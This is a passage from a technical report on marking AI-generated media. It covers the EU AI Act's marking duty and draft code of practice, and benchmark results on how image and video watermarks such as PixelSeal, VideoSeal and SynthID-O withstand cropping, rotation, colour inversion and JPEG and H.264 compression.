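Neither watermarks nor C2PA metadata do well in every row of the table, which is a reason to use both. Recital 133, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques but doesn't require any one of them.

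The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material that the user supplied. A tool that sharpens a photograph would probably be exempt, while one that replaces a face would not. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. Companies that breach the duty can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

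Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave generators already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, while those launched after it had to comply from the start. Amazon's Titan and Nova image and video generators were due to leave Bedrock before the December deadline.

Many companies build products on another company's model and depend on that company's documentation to know whether the output is marked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small European games business reads the European Commission's guidelines on the Act as letting a company rely on the model provider's marking instead of adding its own. The owner could find no definitive statement on whether text from the Gemini API carries SynthID.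 A company that buys image generation faces the same problem if its supplier's documentation is vague.

### The code of practice

The Commission also had independent experts draw up a voluntary code of practice, to give providers a more concrete way to show that they comply. The first draft, from December 2025, reflected the view that no single technique meets all four requirements. It called for companies to combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, and to add fingerprinting or logging where necessary. The second draft, from March 2026, kept the two main layers and made fingerprinting and logging optional.

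The first draft of the code would also have companies offer a free interface or public detector that lets people check, with a confidence score, whether content came from the company's system. The marks would have to withstand ordinary alterations such as cropping, compression, mirroring and changes of resolution or format. Companies sign the final code, so the drafts show what the experts were aiming for and not the exact commitments.

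Each provider in the earlier table falls short of the first draft in some way. Google's site is public and free, but it returns no score. Amazon described a score for Nova, but documents no public way to obtain it. OpenAI applies both layers to its images, but reports the watermark only as "detected" or "not detected". Providers would also need to explain what a confidence score measures, since Amazon alone has described its scores in two different ways.

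## Laboratory tests on images: resizing, rotation, flipping, colour inversion, cropping and JPEG

Providers rarely give numbers for how well their own watermarks survive editing, so most measurements come from openly available watermarks. The results do not transfer to a closed system such as Amazon's, but they show which edits do the most damage and why.

### The October 2026 benchmark

The image test by Kazempourradi and colleagues covers 25 configurations, each consisting of one watermark at one strength. Ten are versions of TrustMark, five are PixelSeal, three are VideoSeal and two are WAM. The other five are ChunkySeal, Microsoft's InvisMark, the older RivaGAN, and the classical schemes DWT-DCT and DWT-DCT-SVD.

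The 85 test pictures come from four public collections: 24 Kodak photographs, 25 larger images from the DIV2K set, 28 professional photographs from an image-compression contest, and 8 panoramas with a wide range of brightness. The researchers embedded a random payload in each picture, keeping it the same across all configurations with the same payload length. They applied 14 alterations, one at a time, to each marked picture.

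| Alteration | Settings |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 90, 75, 60 and 50 |
| WebP compression, a newer format | Quality 80 and 60 |
| Shrinking | To 75% and 50% of the width and height |
| Cropping around the centre | Keeping 90%, 70% and 50% of each side |
| Blur | Gaussian, with a spread of one pixel |
| Brightness | Multiplied by 0.8 and by 1.2 |

To pass, a configuration needed a bit accuracy of at least 0.95 after JPEG compression at quality 75, both across all 85 pictures and on whichever of the four collections was hardest for it. It also needed an open licence and acceptable evidence on false positives. Eighteen of the 25 configurations passed. PixelSeal at strength 0.125 reached 0.95 across all the pictures but not on the Kodak photographs. RivaGAN kept 99.6% of its bits and failed only because its licence is unclear.

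Each configuration produced 1,190 altered copies, but the results are not independent, because copies of the same picture tend to survive or fail together. The researchers therefore estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap over pictures. They drew 85 pictures at random from the 85, allowing repeats, and calculated the average. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the averages. For PixelSeal at strength 0.15, the PSNR of 48.3 dB has a range of 47.8 to 48.7 dB. They report such ranges for picture quality but not for bit accuracy, so small differences between the bit accuracies below may be due to chance. In a percentage of the 85 pictures, one picture makes a difference of 1.2 points.

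The researchers work for a company that makes provenance software, but the company developed none of the watermarks they tested. Like the other tests in this section, theirs measures how well watermarks survive ordinary handling, not deliberate attempts to remove or forge them.

The 14 alterations do not include rotation, flipping or colour inversion. The best figures for rotation and flipping come from developers who tested their own watermark against others. At Meta, Souček and colleagues compared PixelSeal with eight earlier models on 1,000 AI-generated pictures and 100 photographs, and averaged bit accuracy over groups of similar edits. At Google DeepMind, Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other models on 10,000 photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. They applied 30 alterations in six groups and recorded how many marked pictures the detector found. They used the same threshold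 for all alterations of a given model, set for an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on altered pictures, because a deployed detector also has only one threshold.

### Resizing

Halving an image's width and height replaces each group of four pixels with roughly their average, so a watermark made of individually raised and lowered pixels cancels out. Shrinking also defeats a classical scheme that reads blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, because each original block now covers only 4 × 4 pixels and no longer lines up with the blocks the detector reads.

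Most current open watermarks tolerate resizing because their embedder and detector networks both work at one fixed size, as PixelSeal's do. In *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024), the embedder enlarges a 256 × 256 pattern to fit the picture, and the detector shrinks every picture to that size.

In a picture 1,024 pixels wide and high, each point of the pattern therefore covers a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. Halving the picture's width and height reduces each patch to 2 × 2 pixels. The detector shrinks each patch to a single point in both cases, so it works from almost the same small picture. Stretching a picture also does little harm, because the detector resizes every picture to a square.

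All 18 configurations that passed the benchmark also survived both degrees of shrinking. But halving even the small Kodak photographs, from 768 × 512 pixels to 384 × 256, leaves them no smaller than the detector's grid. The benchmark does not test thumbnails of 128 × 128 pixels, which have only a quarter as many pixels as that grid. Enlarging such a thumbnail cannot restore the lost detail.

### Rotation

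Turning a picture by an angle θ moves the pixel at position (x, y), measured from the centre, to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

Rotation usually moves a pixel to a position between pixels, so the program blends neighbouring values, which blurs the image slightly. The displacement matters more than the blur, because a detector that looks for each part of the pattern in a fixed place finds other parts there instead. On the detector's 256 × 256 grid, a point at the middle of an edge moves by about 2 pixels at one degree of rotation, 11 at five degrees and 22 at ten.

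Resizing to a standard square does not help, because most programs trim the tilted corners and leave an upright rectangle whose outline no longer shows the angle. A quarter turn preserves every pixel value exactly because it involves no blending, but it moves the same point on the edge by 181 pixels.

Besides the templates and ring patterns described earlier, designers have two main remedies. One is to rotate pictures during training, as the PixelSeal team did, so that the networks find a pattern they can read at several angles. The other is to run the detector more than once, on different orientations of the picture. Quarter turns and mirroring produce only eight orientations. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried all eight with Meta's PDQ fingerprint and raised the share of altered copies it found from 49.5% to 54.6% at the same rate of false matches.

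The same approach would reduce a watermark detector's accuracy only slightly. Eight attempts multiply the chance of a false alarm by at most eight, and for a 256-bit payload, requiring 170 matching bits instead of 167 brings that chance back below one in a million. But the approach takes eight times as much computing, and it doesn't help if someone has straightened the picture by three degrees.

TrustMark has trouble with small rotations. Kazempourradi and colleagues paired it with a fingerprint on altered product photographs. Rotating a photograph by five degrees or skewing it slightly moved the watermark out of the grid in which TrustMark reads its bits, but the fingerprint still identified the picture. Neither method worked on rotations of 15 degrees or more.

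### Flipping

A horizontal flip moves the pixel in column x of an image W pixels wide to column W − 1 − x. The pixel values don't change, so the flipped image contains the whole watermark, mirrored left to right.

In the classical schemes, mirroring prevents detection because it changes the signs of the DCT coefficients. When a block of eight pixels is mirrored, the half of the coefficients that belong to symmetrical wave patterns stay the same, and the other half change sign. A detector that multiplies each coefficient by its expected sign and adds up the results then gets a total close to zero, because about half the products have the wrong sign. This is no better than the result for an unmarked picture, even though the watermark is undamaged.

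Neural detectors can learn to detect watermarks in mirrored images if their training includes such images. This ability is easy to add because a flip loses no information, whereas a heavy crop permanently removes part of the signal. Many photo apps offer flipping, and some phones mirror selfies automatically, so it is one of the edits people are most likely to make without trying to hide anything.

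The next table compares seven watermarks after geometric changes. Meta's column gives average bit accuracy on AI-generated pictures, and Google's gives the share of marked photographs that the detector found at each change's most severe setting. The two columns do not cover identical sets of edits. Gowal and colleagues say any large system should withstand rotations and flips, and Souček and colleagues list cropping, resizing and rotation as typical geometric changes.

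| Watermark | Payload bits | Bit accuracy (Meta's test) | Pictures found (Google's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | Not included | 99.97% |
| PixelSeal | 256 | 0.95 | Not included |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 0.83 | 52% |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 96 | 0.80 | 39% |
| WAM | 32 | 0.77 | 76% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 0.67 | 26% |
| MBRS (2021) | 256 | 0.52 | Not included |

Fernandez and colleagues released VideoSeal 0.0 in December 2024 and reported that it outperformed MBRS, TrustMark and WAM after crops, perspective changes and "small rotations". A year later it was well behind PixelSeal in Meta's own test, so results from 2024 are a poor guide to what the best watermarks can now withstand.

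A watermark's resistance to compression does not reliably predict its resistance to geometric change. MBRS read essentially all of its bits after compression but did no better than guessing after geometric changes.

Average bit accuracy can hide large differences between edits. If a decoder recovers every bit after half of the edits and does no better than chance after the other half, its average is 0.75, so a figure of 0.80 may describe a watermark that survives some edits perfectly and others not at all. WAM has a lower bit accuracy than either version of VideoSeal but a much higher detection rate. Much of that advantage comes from WAM's separate output for whether a watermark is present. When Gowal and colleagues instead counted matching payload bits, they detected WAM's watermark in only about 49% of the images.

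SynthID-O has a large lead, but Google ran the test and chose the 30 alterations. PixelSeal came out two months after Google's paper, and neither test compares it with SynthID-O, although they are the two strongest watermarks in the table.

### Colour inversion and brightness

Colour inversion turns a picture into its negative by replacing every value v with 255 − v. If the embedder raised a value from 120 to 121, inversion gives 134, where the unmarked picture would have given 135. The mark's +1 has become −1. For a whole picture x with an added signal αw, the result is

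255 − (x + αw) = (255 − x) − αw

Inverting the colours of a watermarked image gives the inverted original with the watermark subtracted instead of added, so the signal's position and magnitude stay the same.

After colour inversion, a detector that averages signs, as in the classical schemes, gets −α instead of +α. Every 1 in the payload reads as 0 and every 0 as 1, so the bit accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0, whereas guessing would give 0.5. Zero matches out of 256 is as unlikely by chance as 256 matches, but the usual test counts only matches, so the detector would report "not found" even though the mark is intact.

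This is easy to fix. The checker can invert the picture back and run the detector again, or compare the reading with both the expected payload and its opposite. Making two comparisons doubles the chance of a false alarm, but requiring 168 matching bits instead of 167 makes up for it. If the payload is unknown, the designer can reserve one bit that is always 1. If that bit reads as 0, the rest of the payload is flipped too.

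None of this is certain for neural watermarks, because their detectors do not simply add up signs. A detector not trained on inverted images might return the reversed payload, the correct one or a meaningless one, and only a test can show which. Training it on inverted images would probably enable it to handle them.

Published measurements of colour inversion are hard to find. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test it on watermarks or include it in the 35 alterations they used for image fingerprints. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O's detector found 100% of watermarked pictures after colour changes, even at the most severe settings, but they combine the results for the group and do not report inversion separately. Souček and colleagues give PixelSeal a bit accuracy of 0.97 on generated pictures for changes to pixel values, a group that includes brightness. Amazon lists inversion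 among the edits that Nova's watermark resists but gives no number.

Brightening a marked picture by multiplying its pixel values by 1.2 also makes the watermark signal 1.2 times stronger, except where values above 212 all become 255 and the pattern disappears. Darkening it by multiplying by 0.8 weakens the signal by a fifth, and rounding to whole numbers adds a little noise. Neither change alters the signal's position or sign. All the configurations that passed the benchmark survived both changes, as well as the slight blur.

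### Cropping

A crop damages a watermark in two ways. It removes part of the signal, and it changes the position and scale of the rest.

Losing signal is the smaller problem with cropping. Keeping half of each side leaves a quarter of the pixels. In the earlier classical example, the mark was five times stronger than the picture in an average over 10,000 coefficients. With 2,500 coefficients, the picture's contribution to the average doubles, but the mark is still 2.5 times stronger, provided that the detector looks in the right place.

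The change of scale is worse, and it comes from the same resizing step that protects against shrinking. If a crop keeps the central 50% of each side, the detector enlarges it to 256 × 256, which makes every detail of the pattern twice its expected size. Keeping 70% of each side enlarges the pattern by 43%, and keeping 90% enlarges it by only 11%.

TrustMark's results follow this progression. Its bit accuracy fell to 0.598 with 70% of each side left, and to chance with 50% left. The next table gives the results at 50%. Its last column shows the number of matching bits needed to keep the chance of a false match with a known payload below one in a million.

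| Watermark | Bit accuracy | Average bits right | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAM | 0.964 | 31 of 32 | 30 |
| PixelSeal, strength 0.15 | 0.826 | 211 of 256 | 167 |
| TrustMark-Q, strength 1.2 | 0.510 | 51 of 100 | 74 |
| VideoSeal | 0.503 | 129 of 256 | 167 |

WAM has the highest bit accuracy because its detector rates each pixel separately and reads the message from whichever pixels carry the mark. But its average is only one bit above the requirement, so pictures that did slightly worse than average fail the test. PixelSeal's average is 44 bits above its requirement, which gives it a safer margin for confirming a known payload. WAM is far better for reading an unknown message, since it gets about one bit wrong where PixelSeal gets about 45 wrong.

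WAM averaged 0.77 across all the geometric edits in Meta's test, so some of the others must have lowered its score much more than this crop did.

To help watermarks survive cropping, designers train on cropped pictures and repeat the message across the picture, as HiDDeN does. VideoSeal 0.0 repeats it in much the same way. VideoSeal 1.0, the version in the benchmark, still failed at 50%, so repetition alone is not enough when the pattern is at the wrong scale.

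Adding a border causes the opposite problem, because the detector shrinks the picture and border together, which makes the pattern too small. In the experiment with product photographs, TrustMark failed when the researchers added 25% padding and when they placed the picture in a captioned meme layout. Pasting the picture onto a screenshot template defeated both the watermark and the fingerprint. Social media posts often have captions and frames, so an ordinary screenshot of a post can do as much damage as a deliberate crop.

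### JPEG compression

JPEG damages an image through quantisation, in which, as described earlier, the program divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. Opening the file multiplies the rounded number by the same step size. In the tables that most software uses, the step sizes for brightness at quality 75 run from about 5 for broad shapes to about 60 for fine detail. At quality 50 they are roughly twice as large.

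With a step of 20, a shift of 1 usually vanishes, since 47 and 48 both round to 40. But an unmarked 49.5 rounds to 40 and a marked 50.5 to 60, so the shift grows to 20.

About one coefficient in twenty is close enough to a rounding boundary for the mark to push it across, so the average shift over many coefficients is still about 1. Quantisation therefore adds noise to a widely spread mark but doesn't erase it, as long as the coefficients vary by more than one step. The mark is lost in fine detail, where most coefficients are so close to zero that they round to zero whether marked or not.

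A watermark that survives JPEG must therefore sit mainly in the broader patterns, where people notice changes more easily. The networks' fixed working size helps here too when the picture is large. In a picture 2,048 pixels wide, each point of a 256 × 256 pattern is 8 pixels wide, the same as a JPEG block, so much of the pattern falls among the coefficients with small steps. In a Kodak photograph, each point covers only 3 × 2 pixels, and more of the pattern falls among the coefficients that JPEG discards. This may partly explain why the Kodak set was the hardest for most of the neural watermarks, although Kazempourradi and colleagues point only to the smaller number of pixels per bit.

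Every configuration that passed at JPEG quality 75 also survived JPEG down to quality 50 and both WebP settings. A sufficiently strong watermark therefore largely withstands ordinary compression of still images. TrustMark-P at strength 0.8 came closest to failing, keeping 95.2% of its bits on the Kodak set, just above the passing threshold.

### Why 98.8% of the bits can mean 31.8% of the messages

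Exact recovery is the share of images from which the detector reads the entire payload correctly. Gowal and colleagues call this code accuracy and note that it falls faster than bit accuracy as payloads get longer and edits get harsher.

In the earlier tables, PixelSeal at strength 0.15 has a bit accuracy of 0.988 after JPEG compression at quality 75, but its detector reads only 31.8% of the payloads perfectly. The other 68.2% have an average of four or five wrong bits each.

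| Watermark and strength | Payload bits | Bit accuracy after JPEG | Whole message after JPEG | Whole message, average of 14 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, 0.15 | 256 | 0.988 | 31.8% | 25.4% |
| PixelSeal, 0.2 | 256 | 0.998 | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| VideoSeal, 0.2 | 256 | 0.997 | 65.9% | 50.6% |
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 64 | 0.974 | 57.6% | 28.0% |
| WAM, 1 | 32 | 0.994 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| WAM, 2 | 32 | 1.000 | 100% | 96.4% |
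| TrustMark-Q, 1 | 61, plus check bits | 0.999 | 100% | 85.2% |

TrustMark-Q's average of 85.2% is close to the 85.7% a watermark would score if the detector read every message after twelve of the fourteen edits and none after the other two. Those two are most likely the crops that kept 70% and 50% of each side, where TrustMark's bit accuracy had collapsed.

WAM at strength 2 has the best average, but it changes the picture much more (PSNR 39.4 dB) than PixelSeal does at either strength in the table, and it carries a short message of 32 bits.

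PixelSeal leaves error correction to the user, and the benchmark applied none. A user could add it by giving up part of the payload. One standard code encodes a 179-bit message in 255 bits and corrects up to ten errors. The pictures affected by JPEG have four or five wrong bits on average, so this code would probably recover most of their messages. It would not help with the 45 errors that remain after the heavy crop. Kazempourradi and colleagues similarly conclude that a service reading unknown identifiers should either use error correction or raise the watermark strength to 0.2.

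Gowal and colleagues add that accuracy can vary widely between positions in the payload, depending on how the designers trained the networks. A provider that measures this can put its most important information in the most reliable positions.

After JPEG compression, InvisMark's bit accuracy in the benchmark was 0.919, below the pass mark, whereas in Meta's test it kept 98% to 100% of its bits after compression. In the benchmark it passed the expected-payload test on every picture, but the detector recovered no complete messages. A footnote by Souček and colleagues may explain the difference. Because of the way InvisMark's developers trained it, 6 of its 100 bits always have the same value, and Meta's team counted only the other 94. The benchmark embedded random 100-bit payloads, so on average three of the six fixed bits would be wrong even on an unedited picture. Correcting for this raises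 the bit accuracy to about 0.946, just below the pass mark, although InvisMark would still fail clearly on the Kodak photographs.

### Several edits at once

The benchmark applies one alteration at a time, but a picture that passes through a screenshot and two platforms undergoes several. Combined edits can do far more harm than any one of them alone. Souček and colleagues tested one such sequence on generated pictures by halving the brightness, cropping away half of the area and saving the result as a JPEG at quality 40.

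PixelSeal kept 91% of its bits through this sequence and InvisMark 94%. VideoSeal 1.0 kept 69%, WAM 62% and TrustMark-Q 54%. TrustMark-Q had kept nearly all its bits after compression alone, but its resistance to JPEG did not help once the crop had broken the alignment.

InvisMark's bit accuracy is higher than PixelSeal's, but the comparison is misleading because InvisMark's payload is much shorter. Souček and colleagues calculated the probability that an unmarked image would match as well by chance, which was typically about 1 in 10²² for InvisMark and 1 in 10⁵⁰ for PixelSeal. Both are far lower than a detector needs to report a watermark, but PixelSeal can withstand more additional damage before detection fails.

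Combinations of edits were also the hardest group for SynthID-O. The table shows the share of marked images that its presence output detected when Gowal and colleagues chose each edit's severity at random within a set range, and when they used the most severe setting.

| Group of alterations | Found, random severity | Found, most severe | Bit accuracy, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.93% |
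| Overlay, such as text and logos | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.49% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% | 99.77% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 97.63% |
| Combination | 99.96% | 98.06% | 89.46% |
| All 30 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.07% |

Under the most severe combinations of edits, WAM's detector found the watermark in 56% of the pictures, VideoSeal 1.0's in 31% and TrustMark-Q's in 21%. SynthID-O's detector found it in 98%, but got about 14 of the 136 payload bits wrong on average. It can therefore still detect that a picture carries the mark, but it could not reliably identify which model or customer the picture came from unless Google repeats that information within the payload or protects it with check bits.

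## Laboratory tests on video: H.264 compression and other re-encoding

Current image watermarks largely survive JPEG, but video compression damages them much more. PixelSeal kept 91% of its bits on generated images after darkening, cropping and JPEG compression. It kept 70% when Souček and colleagues tested generated videos with H.264 in place of JPEG. JPEG compresses one image at a time, while a video codec, the program that compresses and decompresses a video, also exploits the similarity between frames, which puts faint marks at risk.

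### How H.264 stores a video

One second of 1080p video at 30 frames per second contains about 187 megabytes of pixel values. A stream of 5 megabits per second carries about one three-hundredth of that. An H.264 encoder compresses the video this much in five steps.

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually keeps the colour channels at half the width and half the height, so four neighbouring pixels share one pair of colour values.
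2. It divides the frame into blocks of at most 16 × 16 pixels and predicts each one. In most frames it copies a similar block from another frame and records how far the block has moved. Key frames, which a player needs as starting points, use only predictions from within the same frame.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the real block, which leaves the prediction error.
4. It rewrites the prediction error as wave patterns, much as JPEG does with the picture itself.
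5. It divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result, and stores what is not zero.

The player repeats the prediction and adds the stored error back. The CRF setting controls how coarsely the encoder rounds that error. It sets a target quality, and the encoder varies the rounding step between frames and blocks to maintain it. The step roughly doubles with every six-point increase in CRF. It is about 9 at the common default of 23 and about 20 at 30.

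### Why a faint mark rounds to zero

In a still background, copying a 4 × 4 block of pixels from the previous frame can predict the new block perfectly. If the embedder then raises half of the new block's pixels by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, in a pattern that the previous frame does not have, the prediction error consists of the watermark alone. If the pattern matches one of the codec's waves, the transform gathers all sixteen changes into a single coefficient of size 4. The codec divides this by its quantization step of 9 to get 0.44, which rounds to 0. The player receives no correction and shows the old block again, without the new frame's mark.

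The table shows the coefficient the player reconstructs, assuming rounding to the nearest step. The ±2 mark produces a coefficient of 8.

| CRF | Approximate step | Mark of ±1 (coefficient 4) | Mark of ±2 (coefficient 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Real encoders round small values down more readily than this, so they lose more of the mark.

A watermark partly survives JPEG because the photograph's coefficients vary, so a small shift pushes some of them to a different rounded value. H.264 first predicts each block, then compresses only the difference between the block and the prediction. Most coefficients of that difference are close to zero and still round to zero after a small shift.

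Prediction can also preserve a mark. If the previous frame carries the same pattern in the same place, the copied block already contains it, so the mark needs no correction. But when the picture moves, as in a camera pan, the encoder copies a block from its old position along with the piece of watermark that was there, while the detector checks for a different piece at the new position. The correction needed to restore the right piece is as faint as the mark itself and easily rounds to zero.

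The colour channels lose more detail. Ordinary H.264 stores one colour value for every four pixels, so a pattern that makes one pixel slightly redder and its neighbour slightly less red averages out. Fernandez and colleagues compressed marked videos with ordinary H.264 and with a variant that stores red, green and blue at full resolution. At CRF 40, VideoSeal 0.0 kept 89% of its bits in the ordinary format and 97% in the variant. WAM, whose hidden pattern is strongly coloured, kept 86% and 99%. The same CRF does not compress both formats equally hard, so colour resolution may not explain the whole gap.

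### Spreading the mark over neighbouring frames

An image watermark can mark a video if the embedder runs on every frame. Marking only every fourth frame would take less computation, but it works badly because the picture flickers if the mark is at all visible, the codec predicts marked frames from unmarked ones, and the detector mixes readings from marked and unmarked frames.

VideoSeal runs its embedder on every fourth frame, which need not be one of the codec's key frames, and adds the same residual to the next three. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests, a longer interval saved a lot of time and barely changed how many bits survived. Visibility limits how long the interval can be. The embedder fits its pattern to one frame's contents, so when something moves quickly, the copied pattern trails behind it as a shadow.

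PixelSeal averages earlier, before its embedder draws the pattern in detail. The embedder first reduces each frame to a coarse description of its contents, which hardly changes over four frames. Souček and colleagues average this description over four frames, then draw the detail for each frame separately. This made embedding 1.7 times faster than marking every frame in full, and bit accuracy after compression was 0.85 instead of 0.86. Averaging at a still earlier stage made embedding 2.2 times faster but lowered bit accuracy by another 0.01 or 0.02.

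### Training through a codec

As with JPEG, rounding leaves training without a usable gradient. Some designers train a separate neural network to imitate the codec. Fernandez and colleagues run the real one and ignore it in the backward pass, as PixelSeal's training does with JPEG:

x_aug = x_w + nograd(T(x_w) − x_w)

where x_w is the marked video, T is the codec, and nograd tells the training program to treat the bracket as a constant. The two x_w terms cancel in the forward direction, so the detector receives the truly compressed video T(x_w). In the backward direction only the first x_w counts. The gradient is wrong in detail, but the detector's errors on real compressed frames still steer the embedder.

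The CRF is drawn at random between 9 and 27 for each training clip. In tests of this approach on small 16-bit versions, training on images first and then on a mix of images and compressed video worked best, with the largest gains at CRF 40 and 50, far beyond the range used in training. Training on video from the start gave very low bit accuracy. The last stage freezes the embedder and continues training the detector. This recovers more bits without changing the picture.

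PixelSeal had no video training. That makes the two models a rough test of its value, although they differ in other ways too.

### Why averaging over frames helps

For each frame, the detector returns one number per payload bit, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. VideoSeal and PixelSeal average these numbers over the clip before deciding each bit.

Suppose compression has left a weak signal, so that each frame gives 0.2 on average for a bit that should be 1, with random noise of typical size 1. A single frame has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging T frames leaves the signal at 0.2 and shrinks the noise to 1/√T.

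| Frames averaged | Length at 24 frames per second | Noise in the average | Chance that a bit is right | Bits right out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 58% | 148 |
| 25 | about 1 second | 0.20 | 84% | 215 |
| 72 | 3 seconds | 0.12 | 96% | 245 |
| 144 | 6 seconds | 0.08 | 99% | 254 |

A single frame has fewer than the 167 matching bits needed for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate, but one second of video easily passes. Averaging the frames' readings before deciding each bit is also more accurate than taking a majority vote among the frames. With 72 frames, a vote would get about 91% of the bits right, because it gives uncertain readings the same weight as clear ones.

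The example assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but in real video they are not. Neighbouring frames look alike and the codec copies blocks between them, so many errors repeat, and averaging does not remove an error that appears in every frame. Fernandez and colleagues still found that reading more frames raised bit accuracy after a combined edit. The averaging method made little difference, as giving more weight to frames with stronger readings raised bit accuracy only from 0.730 to 0.742.

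### VideoSeal by compression level

Fernandez and colleagues tested VideoSeal 0.0, the 96-bit version from December 2024, on camera footage from many countries, reading the watermark from the first three seconds of each clip. They also applied image watermarks to the same clips, spreading each mark over four frames as VideoSeal does. The bottom row shows the share of bits that must match to keep the chance of a false match below one in a million.

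| Alteration | VideoSeal 0.0 | TrustMark | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H.264, CRF 30 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| H.264, CRF 40 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| H.264, CRF 50 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| H.265, CRF 30 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| H.265, CRF 40 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Crop to half the area | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| H.264 at CRF 30, half-area crop, half brightness | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
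| The same at CRF 40 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Share of bits needed | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

H.265 is the successor to H.264. Its CRF scale is different, so the rows for the two codecs are not directly comparable.

Compression alone does little harm up to CRF 30. At CRF 40, where the picture is visibly poor, VideoSeal's average is still comfortably above the threshold, but at CRF 50 it falls below. Amazon says Nova's watermark withstands H.264 but doesn't give a CRF, so its claim could refer to any of these compression levels.

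TrustMark, an image watermark not trained on video, did better than VideoSeal under moderate compression but worse when the frame changed shape. The testers could read all of WAM's bits correctly after cropping and nearly all after compression at CRF 30, but only 61% when they combined the two with darkening. After a 90-degree rotation, the detector for VideoSeal 0.0 read 49% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing.

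The paper's main text gives a chance-match probability of about one in a million (10⁻⁶·¹) for the combined edit at CRF 30. Its detailed results give that figure for CRF 40, and a much lower probability of 10⁻¹⁶·⁶ for CRF 30.

### PixelSeal against VideoSeal

A year later, Souček and colleagues compared PixelSeal with both versions of VideoSeal and the older RivaGAN. They used 121 clips generated by Meta's Movie Gen and 96 camera clips, again reading the first three seconds. The table gives average bit accuracy for each group of edits. The combined group is cropping, a brightness change and H.264.

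| Watermark | Payload bits | Compression: generated / camera | Geometric change: generated / camera | Combined: generated / camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 256 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.59 |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 96 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| RivaGAN | 32 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.56 |

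PixelSeal outperforms the other methods on video in every group of edits except compression alone, where VideoSeal 1.0 is slightly ahead, although the PixelSeal paper claims a lead over all of them. VideoSeal's small lead fits the idea that training through a codec helps. PixelSeal has a much larger lead under geometric changes, which also keeps it ahead when those changes are combined with compression.

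An average of 0.68 corresponds to 174 correct bits out of 256, only seven more than the one-in-a-million threshold. An unmarked clip would match that well by chance about once in 200 million times. But when the testers calculated this probability for each result and averaged the exponents, they got about 10⁻²⁴. Both figures can be right only if the results vary widely, with some copies keeping nearly all their bits and others matching only about half, as an unmarked clip would. A service using PixelSeal would therefore detect some of these clips with near certainty and miss others.

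### The October 2026 benchmark

The watermarks' own developers ran both of those tests. In their independent benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested PixelSeal, VideoSeal 1.0 and ChunkySeal on the first 2.5 seconds of six standard 1080p test clips, including a kayak on rough water, a running crowd and an animated film trailer.

The test applied one of eight alterations to each marked clip, which was first stored without loss so that nothing else could damage the mark. Four alterations were H.264 compression at CRF 18, 22, 23 and 28, and two were H.265 compression at CRF 23 and 28. The other two halved the clip's width and height, or cropped it to the central 75% of its width and height, before compressing it with H.264 at CRF 23. To pass, a watermark had to keep at least 95% of its bits at CRF 23, both on average and on its worst clip.

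VMAF in the table is a video quality score from 0 to 100 that engineers commonly use to tune encoders. The last column counts the copies, out of 48 (six clips, each altered in eight ways), from which the detector read the whole payload without an error.

| Watermark and strength | PSNR (dB) | VMAF | Bit accuracy at CRF 23 | Worst clip | Complete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, 0.2 | 46.0 | 95.5 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 28 |
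| PixelSeal, 0.4 | 40.1 | 86.0 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 37 |
| VideoSeal, 0.2 | 46.2 | 94.0 | 0.986 | 0.922 | 24 |
| VideoSeal, 0.4 | 40.3 | 82.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 42 |
| VideoSeal, 0.7 | 35.5 | 66.6 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 22 |
| VideoSeal, 1.1 | 31.6 | 54.6 | 0.954 | 0.902 | 0 |
| ChunkySeal, 0.2 | 44.5 | 96.4 | 0.891 | 0.652 | 1 |

At the default strength of 0.2, PixelSeal and VideoSeal each failed on one clip, PixelSeal on the crowd and VideoSeal on a shot of aspen trees. Both passed at 0.4. PixelSeal needed only 0.15 on still images, so video needs a much stronger mark. This lowers picture quality, as the typical change per pixel value rises from about 1 step to about 2.5.

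Beyond that point, a stronger watermark stops helping. VideoSeal did worse at strength 1.1 than at 0.4 after all eight alterations. The researchers explain that the codec damages strong patterns too, and that the detector had not been trained at 1.1.

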